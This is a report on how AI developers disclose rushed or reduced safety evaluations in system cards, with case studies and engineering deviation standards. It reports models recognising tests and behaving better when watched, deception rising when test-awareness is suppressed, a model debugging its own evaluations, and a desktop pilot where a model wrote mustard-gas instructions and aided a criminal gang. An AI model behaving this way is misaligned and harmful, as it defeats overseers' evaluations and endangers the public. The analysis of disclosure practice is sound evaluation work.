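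A system card can mislead in this way without anyone intending it. The engineer who cut the tests short may never see the summary, and its writer may know only the scores. Outsiders can seldom establish what either of them intended. Intent should affect how harshly people judge the company, but readers deciding whether to rely on a sentence need a test they can apply to the sentence itself.

In another of Saul's cases, Fred carefully explains the shortage, but someone edits out the explanation before the interview goes viral. By the reasonable-reader test, the edited clip is misleading but Fred's original interview is not. A developer can use the same defence when a news story omits a caveat that the developer printed right beside the result. The defence is weaker if the caveat was on page 90, because anyone quoting the summary would almost certainly leave it out.

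#### Literal truth

The other rival test is whether every sentence is true. Every report should meet this test at a minimum. Its main advantage is that people can check it, often without arguing about what readers might think, and a company can train its staff to follow it. It also preserves the precise wording that Shiffrin values and expert readers depend on.

But this test would allow the malicious reference letter and the killer's joke about the parachute. It also doesn't limit which true facts a developer chooses to report. The forum essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* points out that people who say only true things still tend to pick the ones that make them look good. A developer could run twenty evaluations, describe only the twelve with reassuring results, accurately and in detail, and still satisfy the test.

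### Five invented sentences

If testers find nothing, they can truthfully report "We found no evidence that the model can do X" whether they had the planned two weeks or only three days. How much that should reassure readers depends on how likely the tests were to find X if the model could do it. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the model had the ability, and the tests never give false alarms. If two weeks of testing would have exposed the ability nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If three days would have exposed it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 15%.

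Adding "in three days of testing" is of limited help, since few readers know whether three days is short. A better clause is "in three days of testing, which left no time for expert red teaming", because readers then learn what kind of evidence is missing.

A developer that skipped chemistry testing might write "We tested the model extensively" and argue that "extensively" describes the amount of work and doesn't promise full coverage. That defense is adequate if neither the developer's policy nor other companies' system cards mention the skipped area, because readers would not expect it to be tested. But if the policy lists chemistry among the risks the company tests for, readers will assume the tests included it. The developer can correct this by saying it tested the model extensively "in every area our policy covers except chemistry". Writing "in most areas" would not be enough, because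 a company that sells laboratory software needs to know which area is missing.

Suppose a system card says "Outside experts evaluated the model," but the experts had an earlier checkpoint. Whether the sentence is true depends on what "the model" refers to. Barber, following Saul, notes that context sometimes completes what a speaker says. For example, a child who answers "I've finished" in a conversation about homework has said that he finished his homework. In a card about a released product, "the model" arguably means the released product, which would make the sentence false. If "the model" covers every version, the sentence is a half-truth. The reasonable-reader test doesn't require settling which meaning is right, because in either case readers will believe that experts examined the product they are about to use.

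The developer could add "using a checkpoint that we trained for another four weeks before release". If it had repeated the experts' tests on the final version with similar results, not mentioning the checkpoint would do little harm.

A system card that says "These results are preliminary" may be accurate when published but mislead readers later if the developer never updates it. Eight months later, a reader may well suppose that the company has finished its tests and found nothing worth adding. The author may have sincerely planned an update, so a standard based on intent would not classify the card as misleading. The developer can guard against this by including a deadline when it first publishes the card: "These results are preliminary, and we will publish the final ones by 1 June." Anyone who opens the card in November can then see that the update never came.

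On page 1, the developer writes, "The model does not pose a significant biological risk." On page 90, it adds that all evaluations have limitations and may not capture a model's full capabilities. Most readers form their conclusion on page 1, so under the test, a fact that appears only on page 90 counts as omitted, even though the developer can argue that the document is complete and that a summary has to leave things out.

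The caveat is also too general. It is true of any evaluation, so readers would learn nothing about this one if it were moved to page 1. The summary sentence itself needs the clause "although we stopped our biology tests after three of the planned fourteen days". Most limitations can stay in the later chapters, but those that would change what readers conclude from page 1 have to appear there.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

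All of these changes make the developer sound less certain, so a company may fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a similar fear about official statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

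In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, for instance that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. For a third group, the researchers replaced the range with a sentence stating that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings were as follows:

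| Rating | Estimate alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people notice the uncertainty without a statistically significant loss of trust. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in its authors slightly. The range was only about 5% either way, so readers who got the vague caveat may have imagined much greater uncertainty.

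When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number in their second experiment, readers did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. Apparently they noticed the range but could not tell whether it was wide. This is a reason to write "three of the planned fourteen days" in a system card instead of "three days".

Single hedging words had even less effect. In the third experiment, readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than readers who saw "116,000". The fourth experiment used a nationally representative British sample and the contested subject of migration, and "around" had no detectable effect. An explicit verbal caveat again lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28, but none of the formats reduced trust in the civil servants responsible. People responded to the caveats in much the same way whether or not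 they favoured immigration.

On the BBC site, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (rated 3.56, against 3.31 without the range). Adding it had no significant effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. Participants chose to take part, and about three-quarters were men.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) supports the main result with a larger sample. In spring 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could reduce both. In a British follow-up with 2,309 people, ranges also had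 little effect on trust when the figures were forecasts.

Findings differ on how giving a range affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

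These results apply most easily to statements about small samples. "The model failed all 30 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 10%" gives readers a number and a range. The word "preliminary" seems closer to "estimated", and many readers may overlook it, although neither study tested that word.

Weak elicitation and missing red teaming can't be expressed as a range. They create what Kerr and colleagues call indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind a claim, but both research teams concentrated on uncertainty about the number itself. The closest result that Kerr and colleagues mention comes from an experiment on British GDP estimates, in which a warning that the figure would probably be revised had no effect on trust in its source. So there is the least evidence about the kind of caveat that a reduced evaluation most often needs.

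Some loss of trust would be appropriate anyway. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people can reasonably trust a number less once they learn that it is uncertain. If readers trust a safety claim less after learning that the tests lasted three days, their earlier confidence depended on not knowing that. Participants in the experiments read texts of a few lines, with the caveat in the same passage as the number, so the experiments did not test the effect of a caveat on page 90.

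## What AI developers and outside testers have disclosed

Developers and outside testers sometimes disclose that they ran short of time, tested an early version of a model or left something out. They differ in how close to their conclusions they place these disclosures, and in whether they adjust their conclusions to reflect them.

### Outside testers with a few days

METR's report on OpenAI's o1-preview is an early example of disclosing limited testing time. METR got access to the model on 3 September 2024 and finished its work on 9 September. It said its results likely underestimated what the model could do. Stating the likely direction of the error helps because most readers can't judge whether six days is enough. In February 2025, METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week and discussed the limits of testing just before release in its note on that model.

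Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on page 119 of Anthropic's system card that Apollo helped write and endorsed. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo declined because it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop.

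Lack of time was therefore only part of the reason. Another week with the same scenarios would have helped little, because the model would presumably have kept recognising them. But the card was public by 6 February, within two weeks of Apollo's first access, which left little time to develop better tests.

Apollo also told readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. Without that caveat, the statement "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" would have been tempting to quote and accurate, but misleading.

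The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days. It looked for one behaviour, sabotage of AI safety research by a model working inside an AI company, and found no instances. In its statement in the card, the institute notes that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody would catch it. The institute tried a limited number of scenarios and tested no other route to harm. The statement doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how rare the behaviour would have to be to escape notice.

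The institute's other figures show why it worried about tests that the model can recognise. Given two conversations, one of them simulated, Opus 4.6 identified the simulation 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models. A tester who relied on such remarks to flag doubtful runs would have flagged fewer with Opus 4.6, even though it was better at spotting tests. Apollo saw these remarks often, so their frequency evidently depends on the set-up.

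UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to hold for the final model. Anthropic needed only a clause to report this, and it addresses the usual objection to testing early snapshots.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours in total questioning them. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, although the checkpoints could still refuse requests. On a test of practical virology, the newer checkpoint scored 52%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it.

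In its opening summary, SecureBio writes that it did not systematically assess whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get round them. It was therefore uncertain whether they would stop a highly motivated user, although it had found the refusals relatively robust in ordinary conversation. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for calling the model's potential to help experts plan "a critical biosecurity consideration".

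Refusals also limited the tests. On most of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, the checkpoint refused so often that too few runs remained to support firm conclusions. In the planning task, the model said it was refusing in every run, but often then supplied an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one. Scoring every refusal as zero would understate what a user could get from the model, while dropping the refused runs would leave a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. SecureBio therefore published the scores both ways for its other set of agent tasks.

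The new checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of filters that OpenAI had switched off for this test. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how often the released model would refuse.

### Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic calls its safety evaluation the most comprehensive it had yet attempted (p. 9). It also says it used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure (section 1.2.4.4, p. 15). Both statements can be true, since an evaluation can be more comprehensive than any before it and still be rushed.

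Anthropic warns that a model with bad aims could influence the software meant to measure it, and that teams working to compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it thinks its standard training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own, and it found no evidence of such aims in this model.

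Some of that evidence came from the evaluations whose integrity is in question, so the second reason is weak by itself. UK AISI's results are a more independent check because the institute used its own tasks, but they cover one kind of sabotage over three days.

The admission is easy to find because it has its own heading in the table of contents and is among the conclusions that led to the release decision. But Anthropic doesn't say there which evaluations the model helped to repair, whether a person reviewed each change or whether any score changed as a result, so readers can't tell which results to doubt. In the abstract on page 3, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 well-aligned without mentioning the model's role in the repairs.

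The same chapter qualifies two other judgements more specifically. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but wrote that this was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attempt such an attack and which abilities they would need. Longer testing would not have improved that understanding. Anthropic also acknowledged that its current cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress because the model had become too capable for them. It scored about 100% on one test when given 30 attempts at each task.

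Anthropic's most precise disclosure is about its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations and then grades its conduct. The audit ran about 2,400 investigations, three for each of roughly 770 starting instructions. Alongside the list of measures, Anthropic warns that the audit is vastly smaller than real use and is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour that appeared in none of 770 independent scenarios could still occur in up to roughly 0.4% of similar ones, which would be a lot of conversations for a widely used product.

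Anthropic left worrying results from one small pilot out of the audit's main scores. In the pilot, Opus 4.6 operated a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The auditing model got it to write, in a spreadsheet, detailed instructions for producing mustard gas, and to work on the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Some of this misuse was absent or much rarer in text conversations. Anthropic inferred that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when a model works through a graphical interface. The earlier Opus 4.5 had similar results in the pilot.

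It is reasonable to try out a method in a pilot before scoring it, and Anthropic lists the finding among the main observations at the end of the audit. But the pilot first appears on page 113, and the abstract doesn't mention that the model helps criminals. It warns only that the model can be "overly agentic" when it uses a computer, meaning that it acts without asking. By the reasonable-reader test, a company that wants the model to run its office software would need the pilot result in the summary.

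The card also opens with a dated list of changes. In March 2026 an improved detector found three more cases in which the model had reached answers to a web-research test by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong, lowered the published score from 83.97% to 83.73%, and noted that it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. Later readers can see what changed and how thoroughly Anthropic checked it.

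### Time pressure on page 94

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. It had asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the alignment chapter, and it printed the review on page 94. According to the review, as quoted in *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), Anthropic assembled the assessment "under real time pressure". The review adds that staff would have preferred more time to resolve open questions and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic replied in one sentence that it broadly agreed with this summary of the limitations.

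The main open question concerned the model's awareness of being evaluated. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased, slightly more than it had in earlier models. If the model is more honest when it recognises a test, ordinary tests may understate its rate of deception. Anthropic did not have time to finish studying this question, which bears directly on one of the most important numbers in the assessment.

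Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports low rates of deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. It repeats the assessment's verdict that the model is "largely well-aligned and trustworthy", with the reservation that its behavior is still not ideal, and refers readers to the card for the full discussion. The passage with the verdict doesn't mention time pressure.

A company that plans to let the model work unsupervised might well reconsider on learning that Anthropic had not fully explained how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, though someone who uses it to tidy up meeting notes would hardly care. The announcement could have disclosed this in a clause such as "although we wanted more time to study how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test".

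It is also odd that the admission comes from an AI model's review. The staff knew that they had been short of time and could have reported the number of days and the postponed analyses themselves. Neither the review nor Anthropic's one-sentence reply includes these details. Even so, Anthropic published an unflattering passage that it could easily have dropped without anyone outside the company knowing.

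### Verdicts that rest on an earlier model

Anthropic has based several recent risk judgments partly on comparisons with models it had already assessed. In the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low given its current safeguards. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

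Both cards include the comparison in their opening pages, so readers see at once that it is part of the case. If Anthropic had written only "very low risk" there and left the comparison for a later chapter, many readers would have assumed that the conclusion came from a full new assessment.

But a verdict based on comparison with an earlier one can become outdated when the earlier one changes. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations, and cited an August risk report. The Opus 5 card, dated 24 July, predates that report. Someone who reads only that card will see a comparison with a "very low" rating and won't learn that Anthropic later became less confident.

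The September change altered the verdict slightly, whereas in the cards for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 Anthropic described the time pressure but left its conclusions unchanged. The new uncertainty came from incidents, not a shortened test, but a developer could treat a shortened test the same way, by moving the rating one step towards caution until it finishes the testing.

### Late and missing cards

A caveat in a model's card doesn't help people who choose the model at launch if the card comes out later. Outside red teaming of GPT-4o continued until late June 2024, so OpenAI must have completed the card at least six weeks after launch. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users as an experimental release in March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. It explained that it releases experimental models to collect feedback before a full launch. OpenAI published no system card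 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's reason has some merit if the company had already tested a stronger model thoroughly, but it could have said so in a one-page card that named that model and linked to the results. Google's reason is weaker because "experimental" describes the developer's plans for a model, and people outside the company could already use or misuse this one.

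A system card published on time may still depend on a document that is not yet public. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, because it no longer wanted to rely on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model could replace a researcher. In the Opus 4.6 card, which was public by 6 February, Anthropic said this report would follow shortly, and it published the report on 10 February. A delay of a few days does little harm when the developer announces it in advance and then adds a link to the report, as Anthropic did.

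Some companies publish much less. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades nine AI companies, noted that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. Outsiders therefore don't know how much testing these companies intended to do, and can't tell whether they did less.

### Comparing many reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with a checklist called STREAM to find out what developers usually leave out. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored each report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies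 for comment.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question from a test, a full account of how the developer had elicited the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. The last two omissions matter most for a reduced evaluation, because readers can learn little from a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried or what results would have changed their conclusions.

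The reporting also varied by test. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google DeepMind's best result was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues did find it encouraging that companies could close most of the gaps by copying what another company already did.

OpenAI's o3 report includes a potentially misleading result on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used a format where the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 had made no progress. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate them.

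OpenAI stated which format it had used, so the report was accurate. It could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report. But OpenAI didn't warn that the format might hide an improvement, and few readers would have worked that out. It did give a clear explanation of this kind for the laboratory-protocol test, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

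Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. It showed that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken one of the tests in a harder format. Even so, learning that a model is at least as good as an expert would give readers a very different idea of the risk than learning only that it is somewhat better than the last model.

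These findings are from spring 2025, and all three companies have released several generations of models since. The comparison also left out red teaming and trials with human participants, where limits on time and staff tend to matter most.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at far more results in much less depth. They built a tool that gathers published benchmark scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits set on the agent.

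In 180 cases where both a developer and an independent group had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the independent groups disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers disclosed 0.0%. In 98.2% of all cases, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons.

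The zero probably makes developers look worse than they are, because a setting printed in a long PDF may never have been entered in the database. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives the effort level and the number of trials for many of its capability tests. The database also covers benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other areas, and independent reporting is more common for safety benchmarks than for the rest. The figures are better evidence that scores are republished without their context, so people who see a score on a leaderboard seldom see the caveats that the developer printed beside it.

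The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies rather than their documents. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Two of the six categories are relevant here. Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, trials with human participants and outside testing. Information Sharing covers published specifications, incident reports, voluntary commitments and public policy.

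| Company | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

No company scored higher on risk assessment than on information sharing, and Anthropic scored a full grade lower. OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute credited Meta with publishing more detail on how it identifies risks. It found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research and no procedure for linking crossed thresholds to release decisions.

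The grades are expert opinions, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Information Sharing measures honesty about testing only loosely, since one of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The difference between a C+ and a C means little, but the gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is too large for the institute's views to explain.

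### Candid cards and inadequate tests

Critics of Anthropic's cards often begin by praising them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 card, calls Anthropic more transparent than any other frontier lab and says this openness made the critique possible. It then argues that the card reveals a structural problem that Anthropic acknowledges in parts but never addresses as a whole. Its first example is the use of Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluations, which it describes as "acknowledged but not resolved".

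That description is fair. Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it. This is a plan for later models and does not change the results already in the card. But if Anthropic had left out section 1.2.4.4, the critique would have been impossible and readers would have been worse off.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its level 3 safeguards, but that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. The system card partly supports his criticism of the process. Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough that benchmarks alone could no longer rule out that it could replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on the staff survey. A weak process can still produce the right decision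 when a model is some way below the danger level, but it becomes less dependable as models get closer to that level.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds the card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, but considers some of its conclusions more confident than the methods warrant. Its concerns are that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that the models grading the results come largely from the same family as the model under test and so may share its blind spots. It adds that none of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

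*I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* calls the exchange about time pressure the most striking passage in the system card and argues that publishing "we have more work here" was the honest thing to do.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one is judging Anthropic's reporting and the other its testing. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that it was short of time, but the admission doesn't make up for the missing work. It also doesn't show that Anthropic hurried more than its competitors. Counting admissions is a poor way to compare how carefully companies test, because a company that rushed its tests and didn't disclose it would give critics much less to quote. If customers and journalists compared companies this way anyway, the next developer with a hurried assessment would have a good reason not to admit it was hurried.

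## Test reports and design reviews in engineering

A developer has less reason to hide a shortened test when its competitors must report theirs too. Testing laboratories already work under such a rule. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories that test or calibrate products, requires reports to list departures from the test method as a routine item, alongside the date and the customer's name. IECEx, the certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the 2017 edition in a checklist.

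### Laboratory reports

Clause 7.8.2.1 lists what each report must contain. The laboratory must state any additions to, deviations from or exclusions from the method (item n), and that the results relate only to the items it tested (item l). The report must also give the dates of the work and identify whoever authorised it. If the customer agrees to a simplified report, clause 7.8.1.3 requires the laboratory to keep the missing information readily available.

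Under clause 7.2.1.7, the laboratory must document a deviation, justify it technically and authorise it, and the customer must accept it, if necessary in advance through the contract. A launch date may explain why a test was short, but it is not a technical justification for shortening it.

If a customer wants a test to go ahead even though the item arrived in the wrong condition, clause 7.4.3 requires a disclaimer that identifies which results this may affect. SecureBio did much the same when it explained that refusals had left too few protein-design runs for firm conclusions. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair its own evaluations but did not identify the affected results.

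A laboratory that did not choose the sample must state that its results apply to the sample as received (clause 7.8.2.2). External evaluators are usually in this position, because the developer picks the checkpoint. They could adopt the rule almost unchanged by writing "these results apply to the checkpoint we received on 24 January" instead of "these results apply to the model".

Laboratories can also require their approval before anyone reproduces only part of a report. NIST (2018), the US standards agency, recommends this for calibration certificates. The rule discourages customers from quoting only the reassuring parts. System cards usually summarize outside tests, so the nearest equivalent is for the evaluator to approve the summary, as Apollo did for Opus 4.6.

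When a laboratory declares that a product meets a specification, clause 7.8.6 requires it to identify the results behind the declaration and the rule it used to decide whether the product passed. The laboratory has to consider the risk of passing a bad product when it chooses that rule. A rule-out claim is a similar declaration and could follow the same format. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff would come under clause 7.8.7, which requires laboratories to label opinions as opinions and document their basis.

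The requirement to report deviations is harder to apply to AI evaluations, because it presupposes a method. A laboratory that pulls a steel bar until it breaks can follow a published procedure that fixes the shape of the bar and the speed of the pull. AI evaluators have no such procedure for finding out whether a model can help make a weapon. NIST planned to offer only a general framework in its proposed standard on AI testing (*Outline*, 2025), because the field was developing too fast for the agency to prescribe specific methods. An evaluator who spends one day on elicitation instead of ten has therefore not deviated from any published procedure.

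ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to develop their own methods, provided they validate them as extensively as the use requires (clause 7.2.2.1). It suggests checking a method against reference materials or comparing results between laboratories. Both are difficult in AI, because no reference model has an agreed level of ability to help build a weapon, and two parties seldom report results for the same model and test. Evaluators can still report deviations from their own written plan, which is why the preregistration that NAAIMES endorses matters so much.

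The customer's role doesn't transfer well either, because a developer that tests its own model is both laboratory and customer, and its acceptance of a deviation protects nobody else. The standard also lets a laboratory list a deviation without changing its conclusion, whereas an auditor who lacks evidence may have to change the wording of the opinion.

### Tailoring in car safety

Safety standards for products go further and let a developer skip required work if it explains why. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers vehicle electrical and electronic systems that could hurt someone if they malfunctioned. Under clause 4.2, a company that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it "tailors" its safety activities and shows that the requirement doesn't apply, or gives a rationale for why non-compliance is acceptable and has that rationale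 evaluated.

The standard also has tables that grade methods by how strongly it recommends each one at a given level of risk. A company may substitute a method that isn't in the tables, but it has to explain how the substitute satisfies the requirement.

Clause 6.4.5 sets out the detailed rules for tailoring. According to Applied FuSa's *Tailoring of Safety Activities* (2026), a podcast episode for safety engineers, a company may omit an activity or do it differently if it records the decision in its safety plan and shows that the change does not endanger the product's safety design. The episode adds that no deviation may create an unacceptable risk. Reviewers and assessors can then examine the recorded decision, but the value of this check depends largely on whether the assessor is willing to reject a weak rationale.

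Anthropic argued that it could test Opus 4.8 less because it had tested a stronger model. This reads much like a tailoring rationale, but to meet the car standard, the company would also have needed someone to evaluate the argument.

Another part of the standard fits AI models well. Suppliers often develop a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, so they work from assumptions about its use, and whoever integrates the component has to check that those assumptions hold. The developer of a general-purpose model is always in this position. If the developer's misuse tests covered only text conversations, it could state this as an assumption, and a bank that wants the model to operate a desktop would know that further tests were needed.

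But an omission is visible in car safety because the standard lists what a company should have done. AI has no agreed list, so a developer can skip a test without anyone noticing and doesn't have to explain why, since nobody required the test. A detailed safety policy can partly serve as that list for companies that publish one.

### A deviation record, field by field

Software developers can use a more formal system. MISRA (2020), a collaboration between manufacturers, suppliers and engineering consultancies, publishes coding guidelines for critical software in cars and elsewhere. Developers may never break a Mandatory guideline. They may break a Required one only with an approved deviation, and they should follow Advisory ones as far as is practical. MISRA doesn't permit deviations made only for the developer's convenience, or those that a reasonable alternative would avoid.

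Its example of a deviation record concerns a vehicle program that multiplies two numbers very often:

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Project, number and status | F10_BCM, D_00102, approved |
| Permit | Reference to a type of deviation agreed in advance |
| Rule | 10.6: do not store the result of a calculation in a wider number type than the calculation used |
| Use case | Storing a result this way to avoid slow compiled code |
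| Reason | Code quality (running time) |
| Scope and tracing tags | One kind of calculation throughout the project, with ten tags for finding it in the code |
| Raised by | Software team leader, 14 March 2015 |
| Approved by | Engineering director, 12 April 2015 |
| Summary | Compliant code would be too slow and could cause the vehicle to miss its legal emissions target |
| Detailed description | The compliant version takes up to 100 clock cycles instead of one, as the compiler's vendor confirmed in writing |
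| Justification | Missing the target could cost over $10 million, and four alternatives were unsuitable |
| Risk assessment | No consequences |
| Risk management | No additional checks |
| Control of warnings | Turn off the checking tool's warning for this calculation only |

The justification is the most informative field because anyone who disagrees with the decision can see which claims to challenge. According to it, the clock would have to run at ten times its current speed, but the processor supports only four times. A different processor would cost about $250,000 and delay the project. The only other compiler is unsupported, and the vendor would not support changes to its own library.

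The numbers also let a reader check the reasoning, which an ordinary statement that the compliant code was "too slow" would not. At the stated speed of 25 MHz, 100 cycles take 4 microseconds. The program has 10 microseconds to deliver its result, so the slow multiplication alone doesn't miss the deadline, and MISRA doesn't explain what uses the other 6. A careful director would have asked about this before signing.

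A developer that stopped its biology tests after three of fourteen planned days could fill in most of these fields. It could name the missing tests, the claims they affect and the person who approved stopping early. It could also list the alternatives it rejected, such as a later launch or a limited release. Anthropic's one-sentence reply about the time pressure on Opus 4.7 included no alternatives, so readers can't judge whether the pressure was avoidable.

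MISRA also requires an end-of-project summary that gives each guideline one of four labels. "Compliant" means there are no violations, "Deviations" means every violation has an approved record, "Violations" means some have no record, and "Disapplied" means nobody checked. Only Advisory guidelines can get the last two labels. If developers checked their own code against a guideline but not the code they took from elsewhere, that guideline gets the label "Disapplied" for the whole project.

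Under this rule, if a developer tested a model for misuse in conversation but not on a desktop, the model would count as untested for misuse. That is too strict for a system card because it would hide useful results. Labeling each setting separately would solve this problem. Newcomers would learn more even from a "not tested" label than from a missing chapter.

A deviation from a coding rule has a known location, and engineers can often work out its effects. In the example, both versions of the code give the same answer, so "no consequences" is a credible entry. A developer that drops eleven days of testing can't make the same claim, because it doesn't know what the tests would have found. It can only estimate how likely they were to expose a problem.

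Some coding rules present a similar difficulty because no tool can always decide whether a program follows them. MISRA cautions that code may still break such a rule even when the tool gives no warning. Similarly, a model that has failed every attempt at a dangerous task may still be capable of it.

### Penetration tests

Penetration testing is closer to AI evaluation because it has no natural end. A company hires security specialists to attack its own network, usually for a fixed number of days, a practice called time-boxing. The specialists could always try another attack, so they report how much effort they made instead of claiming that they finished.

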